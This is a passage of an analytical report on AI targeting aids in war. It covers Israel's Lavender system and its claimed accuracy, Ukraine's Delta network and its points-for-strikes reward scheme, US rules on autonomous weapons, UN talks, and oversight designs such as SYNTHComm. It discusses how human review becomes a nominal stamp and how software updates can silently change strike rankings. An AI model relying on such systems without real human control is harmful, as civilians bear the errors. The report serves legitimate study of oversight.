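His figure has become less precise as others have repeated it. *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, a partisan summary by Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber of a later +972 investigation, gives 20 seconds as the army's average, though nobody has published the data needed to calculate one.

+972's sources also disagree about dates. Some said the army gave sweeping approval to use Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. An officer called E. said the army bombed junior suspects en masse only in the first week or two, then stopped, mainly to save bombs. Another said that a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza, the army extended its tracking to everybody Lavender had marked. If E. is right, much of this bombing came before the approval that supposedly caused it. The widely quoted figure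 of 37,000 is the number of potential targets at the list's peak, and no source says how many of them the army attacked.

Outsiders have little evidence to settle these questions. +972 shared its sources' accounts with the Guardian, according to Fortune (2024), so the newspaper's coverage is not independent confirmation. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that nobody can fully judge the claims without access to the systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four of the Israeli military's digital tools rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* reports that the organisation sent the military detailed questions in May 2024 and received no reply. No official inquiry appears to have published Lavender's error rate or how long reviews of its recommendations took.

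### What the 90 per cent figure measured

According to +972 Magazine, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found that it had correctly identified 90 per cent of them as affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved Lavender for general use. An error rate of 10 per cent across 37,000 names would mean that 3,700 people were wrongly listed.

The sample of 400 names was large enough that chance would move the result by only about 3 percentage points either way. But the staff were checking for affiliation with Hamas, which also governed Gaza, and that is broader than membership of its military wing. If 360 of the 400 people were affiliated but 60 of those were police or civil defence workers, the software would score 90 per cent while only 75 per cent of the people were fighters. The IDF's own standard for a lawful target is membership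 of an organised armed group or direct participation in hostilities.

A rough comparison also casts doubt on the 90 per cent accuracy figure. If it held for all 37,000 people Lavender marked, 33,300 of them would be militants, but the 2023 investigation gives Israel's estimate of Hamas's membership in Gaza as about 30,000. Members of Islamic Jihad, whom Lavender also covered, could account for the difference. So could a loose definition of membership, or a threshold for marking people that fell after the test.

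Even a correct classification can lead to the wrong person's death. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes occurred because a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else. Checking whether the registered owner belongs to Hamas would not reveal who is carrying the phone that night. The army used separate tracking software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", to alert officers when a marked person entered his family's home. The sources said some strikes destroyed houses when the target was not there.

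### Three decisions behind "the AI chose"

+972's headline calls Lavender the machine "directing Israel's bombing spree". Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes another name in circulation, "Crimes Against Humanity Machine". Saying that "the AI chose" a target conflates classifying a person, setting a threshold and an acceptable number of civilian deaths, and approving a particular strike. Lavender's reported score is part of the classification, though the developers' labels shaped it.

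People set the limits on expected civilian deaths. In the 2023 investigation, a source said that a general directive of "Collateral Damage 5" authorised strikes on all target files with five or fewer expected civilian deaths. Raising the limit to 15 would make many more files eligible, even with no new information about the people in them.

+972's sources said in 2024 that the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior suspect in the early weeks of the war, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. B. recalled that the limit for junior suspects fell from 15 to five after a week, which made attacks difficult because a family at home could exceed it, and then rose again. Common Dreams' *Israel Accused of Using AI to Pick Iran Targets* (2026) cites a New York Times investigation that reported limits of 20 civilian deaths per strike and 500 per day, and said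 the army lifted the daily limit after a few days. By comparison, an American general who helped run the air campaign against Islamic State said his forces normally allowed no civilian deaths for a low-level commander, and he needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15.

The IDF reject this account. They say officers weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage separately for every strike, and that their procedures forbid approval by category. This conflict is hard to explain as a difference between rules and practice, because the sources describe the fixed limits as orders. If the sources are right, whoever issued those orders effectively had authority over thousands of strikes without looking at any of them.

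That person was not always a senior commander. One source told +972 that when the number of attacks fell, he added about 1,200 people to the tracking software on his own initiative. He said that in retrospect this seemed a serious decision, and that such decisions were not made at high levels. At the other end of the hierarchy, TRT Haber relays a claim that when Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu was told after 48 hours that the army had struck 1,500 targets, he asked why it had not struck 5,000.

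Testimony from October 2026 suggests that the demand for low-ranking targets did not depend on Lavender. Common Dreams' *IDF Vets* summarises interviews by the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, in which a veteran recalled that reservists with no intelligence experience sat in the Targeting Directorate looking for "the small fry" and marked people who displayed Hamas symbols on Facebook. This was crude classification by hand. The policy that had widened the definition of a target would have produced bad nominations even without a model, but software let the military apply it to far more people.

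### What a reviewer could still stop

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each junior suspect, often listening to a voice to check that it was a man's. He thought he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The army assumed that a woman on the list was a mistake, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. Suppose 100 names in 1,000 are wrong, and 30 of those belong to women. A check that identified every suspect's sex correctly would remove the 30 women but approve all 70 civilian men.

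If his account is accurate, human control was nominal, but lack of time does not fully explain why. B. checked dozens of people a day, and at 20 seconds each, 90 checks take only half an hour. He said the short check became the protocol after staff saw that Lavender was right most of the time. Another officer argued that a junior militant wasn't worth an analyst's time. Superiors had decided how much checking a person's life warranted. The reviewer could have spent longer on a name, but the protocol gave him no reason to, and the officers said they had to treat Lavender's classification as an order.

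The operational commander who approved the strike had more formal authority than the reviewer but may have known less about the intelligence. Former officials told The Washington Post that an analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but that reports to senior commanders left out whether an algorithm or a human source had produced the intelligence. A commander who didn't know which names came from Lavender could not treat those names more cautiously.

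His estimate of civilian harm could also depend on software. A soldier described an operation against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza, in which analysts compared the number of mobile phones connected to a nearby tower with the district's estimated population. If the result was 25 per cent or less, the screen showed green and the building could go to a commander for a decision.

This method could undercount the people in a district. Suppose 1,000 people normally live there and 500 remain, including 250 children without phones and 50 adults whose batteries are flat. The tower detects 200 phones, so the software calculates an occupancy of 20 per cent and shows green, when the true figure is 50 per cent. A particular building could also be full even if the district were nearly empty. The IDF say that they use a variety of methods to make such estimates as accurate as possible. The soldier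 thought that the older method, phoning residents to check whether they were home, was more accurate but much slower.

The decision-makers seem to have known what they were approving in the 31 October 2023 attack on the Hamas commander Ibrahim Biari. Veterans told Haaretz that intelligence placed him in a tunnel beneath one of several occupied buildings in the Jabalia refugee camp but did not show which one. The IDF calculated that bombing all of them would kill or wound roughly 100 people, and referred the decision to the chief of staff. The army struck without an evacuation because officers feared Biari would escape and believed he was killing Israeli soldiers. The strike killed at least 126 people, and a veteran later put the toll at around 250. Common Dreams calls the attack "AI-aided", but help in finding Biari would not have determined how many other people the army was prepared to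 kill with him.

Similar claims appeared after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in 2026. Trita Parsi of the Quincy Institute, an American foreign policy think tank, suggested that AI had selected a Tehran park called "Police Park" as a target because of its name, and that nobody had checked. That is possible, but a person working quickly from a map could make the same mistake, and Parsi offered no evidence of how the park was chosen.

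### Did Lavender learn from the war?

People changed what Lavender produced by choosing its training labels and moving its threshold. Lavender also changed how people worked, because a good test result led the army to stop most of the checking. B. also said that the machine "did it coldly," which "made it easier," and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

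Unit 8200 as a whole changed over a longer period. According to The Washington Post, its leaders cut Arabic specialists and removed several officers whom they considered resistant to AI. By October 2023, 60 per cent of the unit worked in engineering and technology, twice the share a decade earlier. An internal audit had found that some of its language software did not recognise important slang. Hamas members often used the Arabic word for watermelon to mean a bomb, and one system could not distinguish this code from conversations about fruit. An Arabic specialist might catch that error, but a unit with fewer specialists will catch fewer errors and may wrongly conclude that the software is making fewer of them.

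No published account shows that Lavender or Gospel learned continuously during the war. The IDF say that staff regularly update Lavender's database and verify its data, but adding records about people does not mean that the model revises its own rules. In a 2021 book on human-machine teams, Yossi Sariel, then the commander of Unit 8200, proposed a target machine that would start with characteristics chosen by people and later find more by itself, but the book does not name Lavender. None of the sources describes a reviewer's rejection or the result of a strike changing anybody's later score. The evidence does show that human policy shaped the machines' output and that this output shaped human review.

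Reviewers' decisions would have been poor training data anyway. In a statement on Gospel quoted by the Northeast Herald, the IDF said the goal was "a complete match" between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification, which an analyst could also achieve by no longer disagreeing with the software.

Records of strikes may be even less reliable. TRT Haber relays a claim from +972 that when a strike killed someone an algorithm had flagged, the army logged that person as a "terrorist". If so, the records could sustain the self-confirming loop described earlier, and the army could not learn its error rate from them. According to the same summary, the army had examined about 150 cases by August 2026, out of tens of thousands of attacks. Investigating a random sample of 150 strikes with independent evidence would be enough to estimate an error rate of 10 per cent to within about 5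 percentage points, but the cases that reach military investigators are unlikely to be random.

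## Ukraine's Delta network and drone points system

Ukrainian drone units earn points for verified strikes and can exchange the points for equipment, so they have a strong reason to document their strikes. They submit the evidence through Delta, a software network in which drone crews, analysts and commanders share one map of the war. Delta helps its users find targets, while the points system rewards strikes on some kinds of target more than others but does not select individual targets.

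### From a drone's video to a strike

Delta grew out of the work of Aerorozvidka, a volunteer group that was experimenting with reconnaissance drones in eastern Ukraine in 2014. According to *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*, targets had often vanished by the time a chain of radio calls reached the artillery. To share targets faster, the volunteers built a digital map on which they could mark them for others to see. The Ministry of Defence took over the project in 2023.

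Delta now combines reports from drones, satellites, fixed cameras, other sensors and scouts, according to *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. At the time of the study, users were adding more than 600,000 enemy objects a month. Each entry has a classification, an image and details of its source, so a user can contact the person who reported it. Users see different information depending on their level of command.

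In Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*, James Andreasen follows one target through this network. Andreasen is a US Army helicopter instructor who spent six months with the American military's assistance group for Ukraine. An operator has thirty live video feeds on a screen, and Avengers, an image-detection program, marks a probable vehicle in one of them. A person checks the image, classifies the object only as far as the evidence allows, perhaps as "car", "howitzer" or "unknown", and publishes it to a layer of the map. A strike crew from another unit sees the entry and can ask the crew that published it whether the vehicle is still moving. The commander responsible for that area already has delegated authority to attack and can use any suitable weapon available.

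No senior headquarters has to relay the report or approve this particular strike, though one might in the American process that Andreasen describes. Senior commanders have already set the priorities, boundaries and restrictions, and decided who may authorise an attack. They can also see the same map and redirect the units. Andreasen wrote his article partly to argue that the US Army should license Delta.

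Putting a howitzer on the map shares an observation, which becomes a target nomination only when somebody proposes to attack the howitzer. Avengers has more influence than the map because its alerts direct people's attention to some parts of the video and away from others. The Ministry of Defence reports that Avengers identifies 70 per cent of the enemy vehicles and equipment visible in the video it processes. A crew that relied on alerts alone would therefore miss three in ten, and the figure does not show how many alerts are false. In these accounts, Avengers does not choose what to strike. Developers have trained its models on growing amounts of data, but neither account describes it learning during use when a person rejects an alert.

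### How units earn points

The points programme is officially called Army of Drones Bonus, and soldiers know it as e-Points. The government launched a pilot in August 2024, according to *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified* (Shevko, 2025). The present version dates from August 2025, according to *Military units have ordered drones worth over UAH 1 billion* (Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, 2025). The government then connected Delta to Brave1 Market, an online catalogue of military equipment, and to a procurement system that arranges delivery from manufacturers.

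The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026) reports that a unit must normally supply at least two videos of a strike. One comes from the attacking drone, whose picture cuts out on impact, and the other from a surveillance drone that films the result. In the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*, analysts in Kyiv say they check the footage and award different numbers of points for a target "hit" and a target "destroyed".

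People can probably keep up with checking the hits. The government counted 151,200 targets hit in March 2026, or nearly 4,900 a day. If each check took three minutes, about 30 analysts working eight-hour shifts could do it.

A state communications agency originally verified the strikes. hi-tech.ua's *Ukrainian military will be able to exchange hitting targets points for drones* reports that the job was then taken over by Brave1, the government's defence technology agency, which also devised the competition and runs the market. Because Brave1 promotes the programme, it has some interest in good results, so an outside audit of its verifications would be useful.

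The full list of values is secret. Officials, soldiers and journalists have disclosed some of them:

| Target or result | Reported value |
| --- | --- |
| Infantryman killed | 2 or 3 points at first, then 6, then 12 |
| Tank | 40 if destroyed, 20 if damaged |
| Multiple rocket launcher destroyed | Up to 50 |
| Soldier captured | Ten times the value of a soldier killed |
| Drone operator killed | 3.2 points in mid-2025, according to one officer; twice the value of an infantryman from April 2026 |
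| Jet-powered attack drone shot down | Five times the value of an ordinary Shahed attack drone, from December 2026 |

Units can also earn points for reconnaissance, minelaying, supply runs and evacuating the wounded. Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* (November 2026) valued the National Guard's 1.7 million points at $195 million, or about $115 per point. At that rate, killing an infantryman earns a unit roughly $1,400 worth of equipment.

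### Doubling the value of an infantryman

According to *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* (Laichter, 2026), in September 2025 the government doubled the points for striking Russian personnel because Russia was increasingly attacking with small groups of infantry. The date is a little uncertain, since Shevko had already reported a value of 12 points in June.

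A crew can estimate what a drone will earn by multiplying three numbers:

expected points = value of target × chance of destroying it × chance of getting usable film

The values below come from the published reports, but the chances are invented.

| Target | Value | Chance of destroying it | Chance of usable film | Expected points per drone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infantryman, before the change | 6 | 40% | 80% | 1.9 |
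| Infantryman, after the change | 12 | 40% | 80% | 3.8 |
| Tank near the front | 40 | 10% | 80% | 3.2 |
| Rocket launcher far behind the front | 50 | 20% | 30% | 3.0 |

After the change, a crew that wanted points would hunt infantry instead of tanks, although nobody had ordered it to and its commander could still send it after a tank. Hundreds of units could make the same switch without a general knowing where any of them was. The DASH planning software also depended on weights, but those ranked plans for one commander, while the weights in the points system influence a whole networked force.

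Officials claim the change worked. The Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’* cites officials as saying that drone teams in the programme killed or wounded 18,000 Russian soldiers in September 2025. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Over 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems, and other equipment* (2026) reports more than 35,300 killed or seriously wounded in March 2026, and credits the higher reward with "measurable improvements".

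The near-doubling cannot all be due to the points. More units joined during these months, Russia was exposing more infantry, and rewarding filmed kills gives crews a reason to film and report more. By April nearly 95 per cent of the units that flew drones were taking part, so there were few non-participating units to compare them with. The ministry could have learned more by raising the value in half of the sectors a month before the rest.

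Soldiers' accounts give more direct evidence that point values affect their choices. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone pilot who now analyses lessons for a drone regiment, said in Business Insider's *Ukraine ‘E-Points’ System Steers Units Toward More Strategic Targets* (2026) that the system was "absolutely" changing which targets soldiers pursued. Shevko reports that earlier, when infantry targets earned only 3 points, some teams chased armoured vehicles while Russian infantry came dangerously close. The value rose to 6 after heated debates at briefings led by the commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi.

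Russian tactics also influence how Ukraine sets the point values. Andrii Hrytseniuk, the head of Brave1, told The Washington Post that Russia pulled its vehicles back because drones were destroying them so quickly, and relied more on infiltration by small groups. Officials then raised the reward for infantry. The old scores suited the previous year's attacks, but they would have encouraged crews to look for tanks that Russia had since pulled back.

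### What officials do with the footage

Reports and videos from the front lead to new point values, new equipment and possibly better detection software for units. People still make most of the decisions in this process.

| Step | Who or what does it | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checking strike videos | Analysts | The analysts described their work to the BBC |
| Changing point values | Officials and generals | Several dated changes, but no public formula |
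| Spending points | The unit chooses; software handles the order | Official guides and soldiers' accounts |
| Choosing drones for state supply | The General Staff specifies the type; a software ranking selects the product | The ministry announced this method in March 2026 |
| Training AI models | Developers | The ministry says the data support training, without naming the models |

Mykhailo Fedorov, who introduced the programme as digital minister and is now defence minister, told the BBC that his team uses the data to propose changes, "but the foundation is always military strategy". The change for jet-powered drones was made by amending a Cabinet resolution, according to Novynarnia's *За збиття реактивних дронів військовим нараховуватимуть уп'ятеро більше бойових балів* (2026). Aircraft had been the main effective defence against these drones, and the ministry offered points to encourage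 ground units to use new interceptor drones and automatic turrets. Ministers can therefore redirect a unit's effort by changing a rule about supplies.

Fedorov has also suggested point values in public. In April 2026 he asked on social media whether a unit should receive 12 points when a Russian soldier in its zone was filmed killing himself, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine may award drone-purchase points when Russian soldiers kill themselves*. The article does not say the proposal was adopted.

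Automation goes furthest in purchasing. LB.ua's *Міноборони змінює модель закупівлі БпЛА на автоматичну* (2026) describes an order under which the General Staff lists the technical characteristics units need, without naming a product or manufacturer. Software then ranks the available drones using their strike records, units' own purchases, and mission data. Products with a proven record receive 80 per cent of the budget, and the other 20 per cent pays for trials of new ones. Fedorov said the system would not generate demand for a drone that did not fly or hit targets. He expects this to remove subjective influence and corruption.

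Which drones rank highest will depend on how the software counts success. Suppose crews fly drone A 1,000 times and hit 200 targets, and fly the newer drone B 100 times and hit 30. A ranking by total hits favours A, so the state buys more of it and its lead grows. Ranking by hits per flight would favour B, but could mislead if crews flew A mostly where Russian jamming was heavy. The 20 per cent reserved for new products gives drones like B a chance to build a record.

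The footage may make better training data than the Israeli army's reported strike records, because a second camera shows what happened and an analyst reviews it. But units have no reason to submit their misses, so a model trained only on verified strikes would have few examples to learn from of situations in which crews were wrong. The ministry could correct for this by comparing the strikes that earned points with the planned flights recorded in Mission Control, Delta's scheduling application.

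### Do the points give units more freedom?

Units can now choose their equipment. Zhluktenko said that his regiment could buy the "specific drone that we like and need" instead of accepting whatever the ministry sent. Business Insider reports that Scott Boston, a land warfare expert at the RAND Corporation, said at a drone summit in Latvia that these purchases also show manufacturers what soldiers want. According to Laichter, units had ordered $1 billion worth of equipment by August 2026, in the market's first year.

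A local commander keeps formal authority over each strike, but if she needs points to replace her drones, the people who set the point values have some effective authority over what her crews look for. How much depends on whether she can get drones from other sources. Shevko wrote in 2025 that many units received only about 20 per cent of their drones through the programme. A year later, Zhluktenko called the points "a lifeline".

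In June 2026 the government announced that units would receive a guaranteed minimum number of drones each month, according to *Міноборони запроваджує нову програму забезпечення військових дронами* (Костенко, 2026). The guarantee should weaken the score table's influence, and it partly answers the complaint that a unit without drones cannot earn the points to buy any. A pilot called Denys compared the competition to football's Premier League, in which a team without the starting equipment never catches up.

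Soldiers also complain about the video requirement. Denys said his crew had recently hit 11 soldiers, seven motorcycles and three vehicles, but that one of the two recordings is often missing. The attacking drone's video may cut out early, or the surveillance drone may be busy correcting artillery fire. A soldier from another drone regiment said that missions 10 to 15 kilometres behind Russian lines did not count when nobody could confirm the result. In the invented table above, the rocket launcher would earn by far the most points per drone, at 8, if crews could film it as easily as a tank.

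Relaxing the rule would create a different problem, because soldiers already dispute one another's claims. One told the BBC that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits and deliberately struck vehicles that were already disabled. Shevko adds that some units withheld intelligence from their neighbours. This is especially harmful in a network like Delta, which works only if crews share what they find. A crew that marks a howitzer on the map may be giving a neighbouring unit the points for hitting it, and the drones those points buy.

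Colonel Yuriy Fedorenko, who commands the Achilles drone regiment, blames selfish commanders and says they are a minority. He described a joint operation with another brigade, after which each commander insisted that the other take credit for a disputed vehicle. His example shows that units can cooperate despite the incentive not to, but generosity is easier for commanders who have plenty of drones. The later decision to award points for reconnaissance is a more dependable remedy, if the crew that finds a target earns enough points to make sharing it worthwhile.

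Officials have also changed point values that soldiers criticised. In 2025 the army officer Oleksandr Karpiuk objected that killing a skilled drone operator earned 3.2 points, while killing an infantryman earned 12. In April 2026, about ten months after his complaint appeared in print, the ministry made an operator worth twice as much as an infantryman, raising the operator's relative value more than sevenfold. There is no evidence that his complaint caused the change. During those ten months, a crew that followed the scores would have preferred to target an infantryman over a more dangerous drone operator.

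Michael Kofman, a military analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, told The Washington Post that "just killing Russian infantry" would not win the war, and that Ukraine needed more strikes deeper behind the front. The ministry seems to have reached a similar view. In January 2026, hi-tech.ua's *Aviation, air defense, and snipers will get E-points for enemy damage* (2026) reported a plan to adjust points for distance to help cut Russian supply lines. By June, Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War thought the incentives were leading units to target barracks, infrastructure and trucks, some more than 100 kilometres away. She considered the incentives one of several reasons for Ukraine's improved position.

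Raising point values cannot solve the problem for work that produces nothing to film. A drone crew earns few points for keeping a sector quiet by deterring Russian troops from crossing its fields. Shevko reports that some units moved their drones from quiet sectors to busier ones and left positions vulnerable. A commander who can see the whole map may have to order a crew to stay where it will earn few points.

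## Rules and designs meant to keep decisions with commanders

The main American rule on human involvement in automated attacks is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The department issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023 without changing its core, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023).

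The directive sorts weapons into three categories by who selects the target, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) explains. An autonomous weapon is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised weapon can do the same, but a person watches and can step in. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Patriot roughly fits the second category in automatic mode and the third in semiautomatic mode.

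The same weapon can count as autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on the orders for its use. The American arms company Anduril markets its Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission by itself, as having an "operator on the loop". But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision to attack, which would make the drone semi-autonomous in use.

"Appropriate" has no formal definition. American diplomats explained at the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgement depends on the circumstances. This is reasonable, since a crew facing a ballistic missile can't deliberate for as long as a staff planning next week's strikes. But without a definition, a commander whose superiors want more targets has no minimum review time to cite.

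### Does the directive require a human in every engagement?

The directive defines weapons that attack without further intervention and sets requirements for them, which would make little sense if a person had to approve every attack. Its wording therefore does not support the claim, made by an unnamed Defense Department official in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office when the revision came out and later worked on the West Point study, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

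The claim is true only if "human involvement" includes decisions made well before the attack. For example, a commander could send a radar-hunting drone over a valley for two hours, having chosen the place, the time and the kind of target. The drone then destroys a radar that nobody has looked at. The commander has exercised judgement, much as an Aegis captain does when setting engagement conditions in advance, but nobody approved that particular attack.

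Practice may be stricter than the rule. Just Security interprets current policy as not authorising any offensive, fully autonomous weapon and says it knows of no report that the United States has deployed one, though the department has not said so directly.

Even with a semi-autonomous weapon, the judgement behind a launch can be out of date before the weapon arrives. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a specific tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly came from that formation.

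### Software that recommends but does not fire

The directive is harder to apply to decision aids because it covers weapon systems. An aid that puts a building at the top of a list does not attack it. If an officer approves the building and a crew launches a missile at it, a person has selected the target, so the attack can satisfy the directive even if software made most of the choices that led to it.

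According to Just Security, it is unclear where an AI system that proposes courses of action would fall under the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that treating a software "kill chain" (the steps from finding a target to striking it) as a weapon system would require a new definition. Commanders are still bound by the law of armed conflict, whatever software their staff use.

The American military's targeting doctrine applies to decision aids more directly, because it covers how staffs choose targets. The Pentagon revised it in April 2026 but did not release the new version. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the revision describes current systems as ones in which a human initiates actions and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also warns that relying exclusively on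 AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, which describes present practice and so doesn't contradict a plan for the future.

The directive is also due to change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline fell on 3 September, but no updated directive appears to have been published by late November. A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a hasty rewrite could shorten testing and limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement.

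Another part of the memorandum, which followed the dispute with Anthropic, matters more for decision aids. It requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. This addresses suppliers' power, but it does not require anyone to tell the commander using the system that it has been changed.

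### Proposals in Congress and at the United Nations

The US Congress may write some of these requirements into law. On 10 June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2027, the annual law that sets defence policy. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the draft repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds conditions that an inspector could check. People would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The system would have to give them adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also have to keep a register of failures and near misses.

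Under the draft, the Pentagon's test office would check performance in realistic conditions, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported on 17 November that Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final act, whose future was uncertain because control of both chambers was about to change.

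International talks have moved more slowly. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons but had not settled whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

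The conference gave the experts two more years to develop the instrument and recommend its legal status. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so one objection can block a measure. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding treaty was still possible, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

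Governments also disagree about what to call the human role. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, Britain requires "appropriate human oversight" and NATO "appropriate levels of judgment and care". In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control", but Australia was not among them. The UN experts use "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The UN talks concern weapons that select and attack targets, so an aid that only ranks nominated targets would probably fall outside a future agreement.

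### A software update during an operation

Three recent proposals go further than these rules in describing how people and software should share the work of command. The following case is invented, and none of the proposals discusses it.

An army division is trying to get its engineers across a river. Its decision aid gives each target nomination marks out of 100 for military value, confidence in the identification, and freshness of the evidence. It then ranks about 200 nominations, and the staff has time to review the top 40 each hour. One data feed has begun to lose its time stamps, which makes the list jump about. At 02:00 the supplier installs an update that fixes this by leaving freshness out of the score:

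old score = 0.4 × value + 0.3 × confidence + 0.3 × freshness

new score = 0.6 × value + 0.4 × confidence

| Nomination | Value | Confidence | Freshness | Old score | New score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rocket launcher, filmed ten minutes ago | 70 | 80 | 90 | 79 | 74 |
| Fuel dump, photographed yesterday | 60 | 90 | 60 | 69 | 72 |
| Headquarters, last photographed three years ago | 95 | 85 | 10 | 66.5 | 91 |

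The headquarters moves from last to first on the list, although nobody has learned anything new about it. By the time the day shift starts at 06:00, the night staff has reviewed 160 nominations in the new order. The commander can still refuse any of them, but her screen doesn't show that the age of the evidence no longer affects the order.

If the supplier's contract follows the White House memorandum, the government must know about the update and approve it. A programme office in the United States could approve it without telling the division. The memorandum also calls for military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, but it doesn't assign that ability to any particular officer.

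Pentagon software rules took effect on 8 September 2026. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that developers must record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, and that a person must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. These requirements would apply to the update only if the supplier's engineers had used AI to write or test it. Even then, the officers who use the list would not necessarily see the record.

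### Synthesized Command and Control

Annett and Giordano propose Synthesized Command and Control (SYNTHComm) as a remedy for the self-referential loop described earlier. They want people to keep the ability to understand, allow, challenge or override a system's output, either when they make a decision or beforehand, through authority over the system's design. The requirements depend on how much the system does by itself.

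| Level of autonomy | What the software does | What the person does | What the design requires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Assistive | Collects data, finds patterns, makes recommendations | Decides directly | Active checking of the output |
| 2. Advisory | Ranks options and shapes courses of action | Keeps primary authority but relies on the software in a structured way | Critical questions about its assumptions and logic |
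| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks and adjusts within set bounds | Oversees and can intervene | Set points for intervention and compulsory reviews |
| 4. Conditional | Selects and acts within a defined mission | Authorises the mission and shapes the design in advance | Built-in ethical constraints and clear accountability |
| 5. High autonomy | Adapts and directs itself in complex surroundings | Oversees strategy, away from the moment of action | Validation before use and limits set by doctrine |

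A force can raise or lower the level to suit the mission and its risks. Three mechanisms support the design: compulsory human checkpoints at defined "escalation thresholds", outputs that people can inspect, and decision logs that others can audit.

The division's ranking aid belongs at level 2, but predefined points for intervention first appear at level 3. The division would therefore catch the update at a checkpoint only if it had listed changes to the ranking rule among its escalation thresholds. Annett and Giordano leave each force to define those thresholds, and a staff thinking mainly about strikes could easily forget to include software changes.

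If the division has listed such changes, the duty targeting officer learns of the update at 02:00 and can compare the old and new lists side by side without reading the code. If 12 nominations have entered the top 40 and 12 have dropped out, checking all 24 at two minutes each takes one officer 48 minutes, or three officers 16. The officers find the old headquarters photograph, and the commander or her delegate refuses the update. The log records the version, the time, the decision and the person who made it.

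Only the update has to wait those 16 minutes, so the division can keep fighting with the old version. Switching back after the update is harder unless someone has kept the old version and tested the switch, and SYNTHComm does not specify either step. But waiting could kill people if the update fixes an error that made the aid mark ambulances as trucks. The division would need a faster way to install such fixes and notify the staff at the same moment.

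Checkpoints can also turn into routine approvals. If the supplier sends five updates a week and one in 100 damages the ranking, the officer will see a bad one about every 20 weeks, with about 99 good ones in between. The short Lavender check reportedly began in a similar way. Annett and Giordano anticipate some of this, calling passive monitoring insufficient and recommending training that develops "cognitive discipline" as well as technical skill. But the experiments on reliance described earlier give little assurance that training will work. The division could test whether it does by occasionally sending a deliberately faulty update through the checkpoint during an exercise and checking whether the officer rejects it.

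The rules for adjusting the levels can also conflict. Annett and Giordano want more human involvement when the risk is high, but allow more autonomy, with safeguards, when time is short. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado faced both conditions, with about a minute to make a decision that could kill people. SYNTHComm does not establish which condition should take precedence.

### Meaningful Human Command

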